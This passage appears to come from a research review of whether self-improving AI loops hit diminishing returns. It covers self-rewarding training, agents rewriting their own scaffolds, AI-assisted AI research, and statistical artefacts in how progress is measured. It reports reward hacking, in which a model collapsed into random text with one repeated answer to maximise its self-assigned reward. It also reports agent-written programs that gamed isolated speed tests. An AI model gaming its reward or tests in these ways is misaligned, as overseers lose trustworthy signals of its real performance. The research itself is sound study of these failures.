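U_s(t) = U_s(0) − (α/(α − β)) · G₀ · (1 − exp(−(α − β)t))

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 10 and the verifier's at 6, with α = 1.05 and β = 0.35. The gap starts at 4 and roughly halves with each pass. The solver's uncertainty falls from 10 to 6.98, 5.48, 4.73 and 4.36, approaching a limit of 4. The improvements are 3.02, 1.50, 0.74 and 0.37, each about half the one before. A larger starting gap would bring a larger total improvement. When b is above zero, learning stops while some gap remains.

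Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of training on maths problems. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The fit is good, but it is a weak test because an exponential curve with an adjustable start, speed and limit can follow almost any smooth series that levels off. The training also directly minimises the uncertainty of the selected answers, so a steady fall in uncertainty is not surprising.

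Lower uncertainty usually went with higher accuracy. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its MATH training problems, for example, rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. Phi-3.5-mini was an exception on MATH. Its correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was slightly positive (about 0.17) when it should have been strongly negative, and after several passes both fell. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model was learning from its own confident wrong answers. In such a run, a curve of uncertainty would show smooth, diminishing returns even as the answers got worse.

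If the judge causes a stall, better information from outside should raise the limit. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead, this raised Phi-4-mini's final accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 3.4. On school maths, where both small models had nearly caught up with DeepSeek-V3, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference. The experiment supplied better answers as well as better selection, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge.

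### When the problems run out

A training problem is useful only while the model's answers to it receive different scores. Yuan and colleagues could not form a training pair when the best and worst answers got the same grade. Chen and colleagues suspected a related difficulty with Llama-3-8B, because whole-number grades from 0 to 5 may not distinguish between answers that are all fairly good.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter maths model write 32 answers to each problem. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 if it didn't. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its reward minus the average reward for that problem.

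If 20 of the 32 answers agree, those 20 earn 1 each and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.625, and subtracting it leaves +0.375 for each of the 20 and −0.625 for each of the 12. Once all 32 agree, every answer earns 1 and the average is 1, so the difference is zero and the problem no longer changes the model, whether the agreed answer is right or wrong. Shafayat and colleagues use this to explain why the model's score soon levelled off and stayed level when they trained it on just the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

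New problems can sometimes restart a model's gains even if the judge has stopped improving. Jiao and colleagues also trained a programming model. Other language models wrote the test inputs, and a majority vote among the trained model's own programs decided the correct outputs. The share of valid test cases rose from 62.7% to 66.8% and then stayed there. But each round added new problems, and the model's score on APPS, a programming benchmark, kept rising, from 17.4% to 18.0% and then 19.1%.

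Training on the same data again can make a model worse. Chen and colleagues also trained both of their models for two rounds on a fixed set of existing preference pairs, with no self-judging. Zephyr-7B's win rate fell from 13.40% after the first round to 4.96% after the second, while Llama-3-8B's rose slightly, from 20.22% to 21.04%. A fall in a later round therefore does not prove that the model's own judging caused it.

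### When training exploits the judge

Shafayat and colleagues found a more serious failure when they trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. At first, the model trained on majority votes improved about as fast as one trained with the real answers. Its accuracy on new problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with real answers kept improving.

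When the model collapsed, its self-assigned reward jumped. It had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This earned the full reward because the reward depended on agreement among 32 answers to the same problem. A researcher who saw only the self-assigned reward would have mistaken the collapse for a large improvement. The model still had new problems to train on when its accuracy peaked. At 16 problems per step, it had seen at most 9,600 of the 17,398 by then.

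Several changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** The researchers took majority votes from the original model and never updated them. Training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy, so updating the judge had brought little benefit.
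- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third avoided the collapse for three full passes. The model reached about the same accuracy as one trained on the whole set with real answers.

The success with fixed labels weakens the hope that a model and its judge will improve together, because here the changing judge made the collapse possible. The result may not apply to judges that write out and explain a grade, since one repeated answer is less likely to get high grades from them.

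A theoretical result also shows how a model can settle on an answer without improving it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. The paper describes the starting model by κ, the average of 1/p across prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer to a prompt. If that probability is 50% for every prompt, κ is 2, and if it is 1%, κ is 100.

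They prove that with a large κ and too few samples, a single round can leave the model giving a probability of at most one half to the answer it rates highest, however the researcher designs the update. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the starting κ decays exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. In this sense, many rounds can make up for a model's initial uncertainty.

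However, the theorem is about confidence, and the model's most probable answer may be wrong. At one setting of the update, with unlimited data, each round squares the probabilities of the answers and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. After one round, the split is 69% to 31%, then 84% to 16%, then 96% to 4%. In three rounds, the model becomes much more consistent, but its accuracy on that question falls from 40% to 4%. If the right answer had started at 60%, the same process would have looked like rapid improvement followed by a plateau.

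The third round in Chen and colleagues' experiment could have failed for more than one of these reasons. If the judge had only become uninformative, the scores would probably have leveled off or drifted, but they fell by five to seven points in three of the four chains. The model may have trained too long on the same prompts, or the training may have exploited errors in the model's own scoring. Repeating the third round with new prompts would test the first explanation. To test the second, researchers could compare the model's scores for its answers with those of independent human readers. If the model's scores rose while the readers' fell, the training had exploited the judge's errors.

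## Do agents keep gaining when they rewrite their own work or code?

Researchers can often check an agent's work without a model judge, by running a program's tests, measuring the error of a weather forecast or inspecting the final state of an app. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 scored agents almost entirely in these ways. In all three, most of the gain came early, so judges alone can't account for the slowdowns in the previous sections. However, some features of the studies exaggerate how sharply the gains fell.

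### Seven accepted changes from 99 proposals

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built AIDE², the system from the first section that rewrites a research agent's code. Every version used the same model and had the same budget per task, so a real improvement had to come from better code.

The system accepted five of the first 50 proposals (2, 6, 28, 39 and 47) and two of the remaining 49 (63 and 85). One further run accepted only two changes, and another only four. In the main run, an accepted change raised the grade by about 0.011 on average, not much more than the 0.004 to 0.007 that the researchers treat as noise. Some of the changes may therefore have been accepted by luck. The next section explains how a best-so-far record can rise through luck alone.

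The researchers therefore tested two of the accepted versions on four benchmarks they had not used for selection. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research codebases to improve. The WeatherBench 2 task, improving a physics-based forecasting program, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The last column gives the scores of Weco's production agent, which its engineers developed over two years. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures are standard errors.

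| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The first 47 proposals brought gains on all four benchmarks. The next 38 brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench, where the score rose by 77 points, nearly three times the standard error of that rise. On the other three, versions 47 and 85 are too close to tell apart, and version 47 is slightly ahead on two. Returns on these outside tasks therefore fell sharply, even though the grade used to guide the run kept rising.

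One reason may be that an agent can make such a large cut to its prompts only once. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. Version 85 uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for further attempts. Version 85 also divides its attempts among five strategies, whereas the starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution.

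Test scores can mislead too. The scoring script for one of the selection tasks crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and version 85 includes a patch that prevents this. Part of the rise in the grade may come from this repair, although it can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues also looked for gaming in separate tasks that involved speeding up small programs for graphics chips. They counted a program as gamed if it was faster in an isolated test but lost more than half of that speed-up, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The share of gamed programs fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, though the last drop is a difference of only three cases out of 38.

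For gains to speed up from round to round, the agent would also have to get better at improving agents. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that getting better at tasks doesn't guarantee this. Srikanth and colleagues tested for such an improvement by having version 47 propose changes to its own code. Three runs of 50 steps ended with an average best grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs from the same starting point in which the human-built agent proposed the changes. Version 47 got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the original run reached, so the grade may be nearing a limit for this model and these tasks.

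### Most of the gain in the first version

In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models act as AI researchers. Each had 24 hours to turn a small language model with a basic scaffold into a capable agent by rewriting the scaffold, retraining the model or both. Each researcher could study one set of tasks in full but could see only scores for a second, the selection set. A third set tested the finished agent. The tasks included repairing software, using apps and giving telecoms support, and only the telecoms tasks relied partly on a model judge.

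Among 28 runs that improved on the starting agent and passed an audit for cheating, the first version to receive a selection score typically brought about three-quarters of the run's total gain. It also brought the largest single improvement in 25 of them.

But that first step covered everything the researcher did before it first asked for a selection score, which could include many edits and some training, so it wasn't an ordinary round. The starting agents also barely worked, scoring between 0% and 2.5% on the five kinds of task. On software repair, for example, the small model couldn't write its actions in the format the scaffold required. Fixing a fault like that can let a model use abilities it already had, much as a fuller first prompt did in the concept task that Huang and colleagues retested.

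The later versions give better evidence of a slowdown. In runs with at least five versions, the share of versions that set a new best fell by more than half from the first half of the run to the second, not counting the first version. Some fall is inevitable, because each version has more predecessors to beat. Xiao and colleagues therefore shuffled the versions within each run and counted the new bests again.

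Xiao and colleagues compared how often successive versions set a new best score with how often they would if the same scores arrived in random order. For example, if five versions score 22, 30, 35, 33 and 34, the second and third each set a new best. Shuffled into the order 34, 22, 33, 35, 30, the same scores produce only one new best, in fourth place. If the real runs have more new bests at some stage than the shuffled ones, the versions at that stage were building on earlier progress. Xiao and colleagues found such an excess only in the first half of the runs. They report this in one sentence without figures, so it's unclear how small a late improvement the test could have detected.

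The longest run, by GPT-6 Astra on app tasks, produced 16 versions. After its early gains, only two versions set a new best, and both came from revising the scaffold and then retraining the model to suit it. A comparison from an Astra run on the same kind of task shows why both the revision and the retraining may be necessary. All scores are out of the same 51 selection tasks.

| | Original model | Model trained with the old scaffold | Model retrained with the new scaffold |
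|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 30 | 35 | – |
| New scaffold | 38 | 34 | 42 |

Switching the trained model to the new scaffold lowers the score from 35 to 34, but retraining the model after the switch raises it to 42. A loop that tested one change at a time would reject the new scaffold and might appear to have reached a plateau. However, the final agent solved only 22 of 51 tasks in the separate test set, so the selection scores overstated its ability.

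Repeated runs by the same researcher also ended at very different scores. Astra's three runs on tool use and memory produced agents that scored 26.1%, 19.5% and 32.0%. Scoring one finished agent three times on those tasks gave a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so nearly all of the difference came from how the runs developed. A single run can therefore level off well below what another run of the same loop might reach.

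### Four attempts at each bug

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues studied a simpler loop, in which an agent tries to fix a bug and then gets three more attempts. They used 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs reported in open-source software, and ran each problem five times. The score is the share of the relevant tests that the repaired program passes. When they ran their scoring program on known correct repairs, it failed 23 of the first 50 problems, mostly because of its own faults. They corrected two of these faults and replaced the problems that the program still couldn't score.

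The table shows how much each further attempt raised the best score so far, averaged over all runs. It also gives the share of unfinished runs that improved when the agent learned which tests were still failing.

| | Second attempt | Third attempt | Fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet: average gain | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet: unfinished runs that improved | 41.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
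| Claude Haiku 4.5: average gain | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5: unfinished runs that improved | 15.5% | 6.5% | 8.9% |

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues name two confounds in the average gains. Solved problems stay in the average and can only add zeros, while the remaining unsolved ones are harder. The loop also stopped as soon as a repair passed, so the effect of further rounds on those programs is unknown.

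The first confound can produce a steep decline by itself. If an agent has an 80% chance per round of fixing each of 50 easy bugs and a 10% chance of fixing each of 50 hard ones, it fixes on average 45 bugs in the first round, 12.5 in the second and 5.7 in the third. The gains fall by a factor of eight, although the agent's chance of fixing any given bug never changes.

Looking only at unfinished runs removes the zeros and makes the decline milder. Sonnet's average gain fell to less than a fifth of its initial size, but the share of its unfinished runs that improved fell by only about half. The 95% intervals for the first and last shares overlap slightly (33% to 52% and 11% to 38%), and the remaining bugs were harder than the earlier ones, so we can't conclude from these data that Sonnet was becoming less able to improve a given program. Further attempts rarely did harm, with at most 2.9%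 of them lowering the score.

The same researchers found a similar slowdown in human work. They compared 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI tools with 9,395 sessions from before the company used them. In the AI-assisted sessions, each saved set of changes was on average about 77% as large as the one before, measured in lines added and deleted, compared with 86% in the earlier, human-only sessions. At these rates, the fifth set would be about 35% as large as the first in the AI-assisted sessions and 55% in the human-only ones.

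Lines of code are a poor measure of quality, because a one-line correction can matter more than a thousand new lines. The two groups also worked in different years and on different projects. Still, the comparison makes it harder to blame the slowdown on something specific to AI, since people also tend to make the big changes first and then polish.

### Does a ceiling explain the slowdown?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that an agent's gains must shrink unless the set of changes it can reach keeps growing. Under their theorem from the first section, gains on a score that can't exceed 1 must approach zero, and the same holds for any fixed ceiling B. If every round added at least some fixed amount c, quality would rise from its starting value V(z₀) by at least cT over T rounds, and would exceed B once T was greater than (B − V(z₀))/c.

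The researchers then apply this to an agent whose model doesn't change. They assume that each model has a quality limit that no scaffold it could build would exceed. Rewriting the scaffold could make new changes possible and keep the gains coming for a while, but going beyond that limit would require changing the model. A computer has checked the algebra, but the algebra can't establish the assumptions that real systems have such a limit and that a new scaffold can make new changes possible.

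A score such as the share of tests passed can't exceed 100%, whatever new tools an agent adds. Gains on that score must therefore end, even if the agent keeps improving in ways the tests don't measure. This means the theorem's result reflects the score's upper limit as much as any limit in the agent.

Open-ended work may have no such maximum, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Limiting what an agent can do in one round doesn't create a maximum either, because an agent that may add or delete only one line per round can still reach any program given enough rounds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect agents to level off even without a maximum, because the remaining problems get harder and agents may overfit their tests, but they don't prove this.

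Shrinking gains are also weaker evidence of a ceiling than they may seem. Gains can shrink towards zero and still add up without limit, although the paper states that escaping the ceiling requires gains that stay above a fixed minimum. If round t adds 0.1/t, the first three rounds add 0.1, 0.05 and 0.033. The total reaches 0.29 after 10 rounds, 0.52 after 100 and 0.75 after 1,000, and it eventually passes any number. Over a few rounds, this curve would be hard to distinguish from one approaching a limit.

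Some evidence suggests that a scaffold can greatly improve a fixed model's results. Srikanth and colleagues ran their starting agent and version 85 with several models and a larger budget. On ALE-Bench, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with version 85's scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either scaffold, so improvements that help a weaker model may add little to a stronger one.

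Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose but haven't run an experiment to separate these explanations. The same model would attempt the same problems with four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every round would run, even after a success, which removes both confounds. If the scaffold determines the ceiling, the first three should each level off, with the better-equipped ones solving more problems in total, and only the fourth could raise its own ceiling during a run. If all four slowed in the same way and solved the same problems, the ordinary habits of editing would be a better explanation.

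### When each round is a new model

AI companies also use their current models to help build the next ones. Each round takes months and involves thousands of people and machines, so nobody can repeat it under controlled conditions. This makes it much harder to tell whether returns are diminishing.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help other companies.

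Even if the estimate is right, faster progress per year doesn't mean larger gains per round. Suppose successive models add 10, 8 and 6.4 points to some score, and take 12, 6 and 3 months to build. Progress speeds up from 0.8 points a month to 1.3 and then 2.1, while each model adds less than the last. If both patterns continued, the total gain would never exceed 50 points. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite within a finite time unless the time needed for each cycle of the loop rapidly shrinks towards zero.

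The research group Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, but adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

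A simple model shows what such a threshold means. Suppose one unit of progress helps researchers make a further r units, which in turn lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

and the process dies out unless people keep adding effort from outside. At r = 1, it sustains itself. If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger to reach that point, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that people would make anyway.

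METR's estimate suggests a stronger loop. If progress doubled from 1 unit a year to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised progress to 1.8 units, which corresponds to an r of about 0.44 in the simple model. The comparison is rough because Naam and METR measured different things, but it shows that AI can speed up research considerably without making the process self-sustaining. Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's later estimate is evidence against that, at least for one company.

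In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction will limit the self-improvement loop even as models become central to AI development, because adding more agents and computing power also produces more loss and repetition. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

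Anthropic's figures fit the idea that some parts of research hold back the rest. The company said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code it was adding to its products and systems. If research consisted only of writing code and Claude's share took no time, research would run five times as fast. METR's estimate was closer to twice as fast. Some of the difference may come from steps that AI speeds up less, such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which to run next. If AI later speeds up those steps too, the self-improvement loop could become stronger, so a slowdown between today's model generations wouldn't show that self-improvement had reached its limit.

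## Can a curve flatten or rise because of how it was computed?

Researchers have to turn a judge's verdicts into one number per round, and the usual ways of doing so can bend a straight line or make a flat one rise, even if the judge never makes a mistake. The examples below assume a perfect judge, so any distortion comes from the calculation or from luck in testing.

### Scales with a top

Suppose every round adds 100 Elo points. The Elo formula from the first section then gives these win rates:

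| Opponent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous version | – | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| The first version | 50% | 64% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| A model 500 points above the first version | 5% | 9% | 15% | 24% | 36% | 50% |

Gains in win rate shrink from 14 percentage points to 4 against the first version, but grow from 4 points to 14 against the strong model. Progress is constant in both cases, but a win rate changes fastest when the two sides are evenly matched.

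In Yuan and colleagues' results, the models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo rose in two nearly equal steps. Converted to Elo points, the steps are 87 and 60, so the second is about a third smaller. With 805 prompts, chance could explain that difference, but the steps looked equal partly because they were measured as win rates.

Converting win rates to Elo straightens the curve, but it can't restore lost precision. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 36 Elo points at a win rate of 64% and 77 at a win rate of 95%. A version that wins all 100 has no finite estimate. Comparing each version with others of similar strength is therefore better, as long as the Elo differences add up reasonably well.

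Marks out of ten cause the same problem. Suppose five essays have true qualities of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and each improves by one point per round. The judge marks them correctly but can't give more than 10. The average mark rises from 8.0 to 8.8, 9.4, 9.8 and 10.0, then stays there. The shrinking gains look like a plateau, although every essay is still improving. One check is to report how many essays have the top mark, which here is three of the five after the second round.

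### Running out of tasks

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance per round of solving each task it has not yet solved. Given 100 tasks, it solves 30 in the first round, 21 of the remaining 70 in the second, and about 15 of the remaining 49 in the third. The share solved after n rounds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 30%, 51%, 66% and 76% after the first four rounds. Each gain is 30% smaller than the last, although the agent's ability has not changed.

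Dividing each round's successes by the number of tasks still unsolved removes this effect. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports that an agent's total success rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70%, 75% and, by the fifth attempt, 79%. The paper interprets this as convergence towards a ceiling. The second attempt solved 21% of the remaining tasks (8 of 38), the third solved 17%, and the last two solved about 8% each. These rates fall less sharply than the gains in total success, and they don't establish a ceiling at 79%. If each further attempt solved 8% of the remaining tasks, five more would bring the total to about 86%.

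The paper also cites a narrowing confidence band as a sign of convergence. But the margin of error of any percentage shrinks as the percentage rises from 50% towards 100%. The rise from 62% to 79% alone shrinks it by about a sixth.

The success rate on unsolved tasks may itself fall because the easy tasks go first, as with the easy and hard bugs in the previous section. Suppose half the tasks have a 50% chance of being solved in any round and the other half have a 10% chance:

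| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tasks: total solved | 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% |
| Equal tasks: share of unsolved tasks solved | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unequal tasks: total solved | 30% | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Unequal tasks: share of unsolved tasks solved | 30% | 24% | 19% | 16% |

In both cases, the chance of solving any given task stays the same from round to round. To distinguish this from a loop that gets worse with each round, researchers can run the loop several times on the same tasks. If the fourth round of one run solves 16% of the tasks left after three rounds, they can check what share of all those leftover tasks the other runs solved in their first round. If that share is also about 16%, the fourth round worked as well as the first.

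Loops that stop on success need particular care because their remaining rounds never run. The scoring program of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues filled those rounds with perfect scores, which a simple count would record as rounds without improvement. By that count, the fourth attempt improved 4% of Claude Sonnet's 275 runs and 5% of Claude Haiku's. This makes Sonnet, the stronger model, look slightly worse, although it improved a much larger share of its unfinished runs. The researchers set the pooled figures aside for this reason.

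### New bests without improvement

A curve of the best score so far tends to rise even if no candidate is better than the first. Candidates of equal quality get different scores, because an agent does better on some runs than on others.

Luck alone produces a predictable number of new bests. Take n interchangeable candidates whose scores are independent and never tie. The second has a 1/2 chance of beating the first. The third sets a new best if it has the highest score of the three, and since each of the three is equally likely to have it, the chance is 1/3. By the same argument, the chance for the kth candidate is 1/k. The expected number of record scores, counting the first candidate, is therefore

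1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For 100 candidates, the sum is about 5.2. The first candidate is a record by definition, which leaves 4.2 new bests without any improvement. About 3.5 of these come among the first 50 candidates and only 0.7 among the last 50, so progress seems to slow. *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows that the total grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Even 1,000 candidates would yield only 6.5 new bests after the first.

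The best score also rises more and more slowly as the number of scores grows. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 16 is 1.77 above it, and the highest of 64 is 2.34 above it. If every agent has a true quality of 70 and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected best score is 70 with one agent, 72.1 with 4, 73.5 with 16 and 74.7 with 64. The curve has the shape of diminishing returns even though the agents haven't improved.

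AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent's code, accepted seven changes in a run with 100 candidates, counting the starting agent. If the candidates were interchangeable, the expected number of new bests would be 4.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 according to the variance formula in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017). Seven new bests is 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and interchangeable candidates would produce seven or more about 11% of the time. Some proposals had bugs and received no grade, so the true number of candidates is below 100, but this matters little because the expected number would still be 3.7 with only 60 graded candidates.

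Srikanth and colleagues report two more complete runs of the same protocol, which accepted two and four changes. The three runs together accepted 13 changes. If all three were equally long, luck would be expected to produce 12.6.

This match is compatible both with real improvement and with luck alone. Many proposals were much worse than the version they replaced, and bad proposals rarely set records, so luck alone might have produced fewer than 12.6 records. The evidence of improvement comes from benchmarks that played no part in selection. On ALE-Bench, the final version beat the starting agent by 254 points, about seven times the standard error of the difference.

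The number of accepted changes can rise without any improvement in a system's success rate. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system accepted 33 changes over its first 59 rounds while a robot attempted a task with a fridge. The robot completed 237 attempts in that period and never succeeded. Between rounds 40 and 65, the system accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost any comparison with the previous version.

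The timing of new bests is more informative than their number. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains that when scores drift steadily upwards, the chance of a new best settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. For one bell-shaped distribution, a drift of 8% of a standard deviation per candidate keeps that chance at about 9.5%. The last 50 of 100 candidates would then bring 4.8 new bests on average, compared with 0.7 without drift. AIDE² had two in that half, which is too few to tell whether its scores were drifting upwards.

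These formulas assume that scores never tie, which is unrealistic for a score such as tasks solved out of 51. Shuffling the actual scores, as Xiao and colleagues did, gives the number expected by chance without that assumption.

### Overrated winners

Choosing the version with the best score favours versions that were lucky in testing. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, and this affects the next round as well:

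measured gain = true gain + luck of the new version − luck of the old version

Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy and each round raises its true accuracy by five points. In each round, it rewrites its instructions in four equally good ways, tests each version on a different set of 16 questions, and keeps the one that scores highest. With so few questions, the standard deviation of a score is about 12 points, so the highest score is, on average, about 13 points above the true accuracy.

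| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| Average score of the winner | 50% | 68% | 73% | 77% |

The measured gains are 18, 5 and 5 points. Nobody selected the starting version for its score, so luck does not inflate that score, and all of the first winner's luck counts as a gain. Later winners' scores are inflated just as much, but so are the scores of the versions they replace, so the inflation cancels out. Selection therefore makes steady progress look like a large first step followed by small ones.

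Many loops reuse the same questions and replace the current version only if a new one scores higher. A lucky score can then block real improvements and flatten the curve. If the current version has a true accuracy of 55% but scored 68%, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 60% will usually lose to it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible mechanism lock-in.

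Researchers measured the effect of selection by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests, and solving school maths problems. Each loop chose among four rewrites per round, and the researchers scored the results on 600 separate questions. When loops used 16 questions to choose rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

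As the example suggests, the excess was also larger in the first round. With 16 questions, measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points for rewrites accepted in that round, compared with 5.2 points for rewrites that replaced an already selected version. This difference alone would make later gains look smaller, although Hu and Tang didn't isolate lock-in as the cause.

Some of the slowdown in their loops was real. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved accuracy on the separate questions. With a newer model, nearly all the final gain came in the first round.

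Selection can also hide a plateau. When that newer model started from instructions that were already good, the loop's own scores in loops with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 points on classifying questions and 14.1 on the bank requests. But accuracy on the separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Hiding the test data from the agent helps but does not fully prevent this inflation. AIDE² graded its agents on hidden data, and about a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current version on the scores the agent could see. But the system chose its winners by the hidden grades, so luck can inflate those grades too.

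The remedy is to rescore the chosen versions on questions that weren't used to choose them. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 such questions, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

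Fresh questions correct the measurement but don't necessarily improve the loop. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new selection questions every round, the final gain was no larger. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't raise the gains of whole runs either, partly because they also rejected real improvements.

### Which scale suits which question?

Whether returns are diminishing depends on the scale. A rise in win rate from 91% to 95% against the first version may be as large a step in Elo as the one before it, but the new version wins on only 4 more prompts in 100. Someone deciding whether to pay for another round may reasonably care more about those 4 prompts than about the Elo gain. A plateau depends less on the scale, since two equally good versions should score the same on any scale, but a scale that has reached its maximum can also give equal scores to versions of unequal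 quality.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Did the latest round help? | Win rate against the previous version, on fresh prompts |
| Are the steps in quality getting smaller? | Bradley–Terry strengths or Elo points, from comparisons between versions of similar strength |
| How often would a user prefer the latest version to the original? | Win rate against the first version |
| Is the agent getting worse at solving what remains? | Share of unsolved tasks solved in each round, compared with other runs on the same tasks |
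| Is the search still finding better versions? | Scores of successive winners on data never used for selection |

The choice of scale also affects the margin that defines a plateau. A margin of 20 Elo points corresponds to 2.9 percentage points of win rate when two versions are evenly matched, but to only half a percentage point when one already wins 95% of the time. A fixed margin of two percentage points would therefore be strict near the start of a chain and very lenient near the end.

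## How much do a judge's verdicts change when nothing else does?

A real judge can also contradict itself, which the last section left out. Given the same two answers and the same instructions, a model may pick one answer on one run and the other on the next. Two studies from 2026 found average contradiction rates between 0.1% and about 14%, depending on the judge and how close the answers were. These contradictions can hide small gains, and if they become more common in later rounds, they can also change the shape of the curve.

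### Ten re-runs of the same comparisons

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable next word and so give the same verdict every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main judge and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as additional judges. Ten models answered the benchmark prompts once, and each judge assessed the same answers ten times. Each run included 5,000 comparisons with the baseline on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2, as well as scores for individual answers on MT-Bench.

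The table shows how often two runs disagreed. For MT-Bench, this means the higher-scoring of two models changed or a lead became a tie. The figures are for the first part of each two-part question.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
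| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

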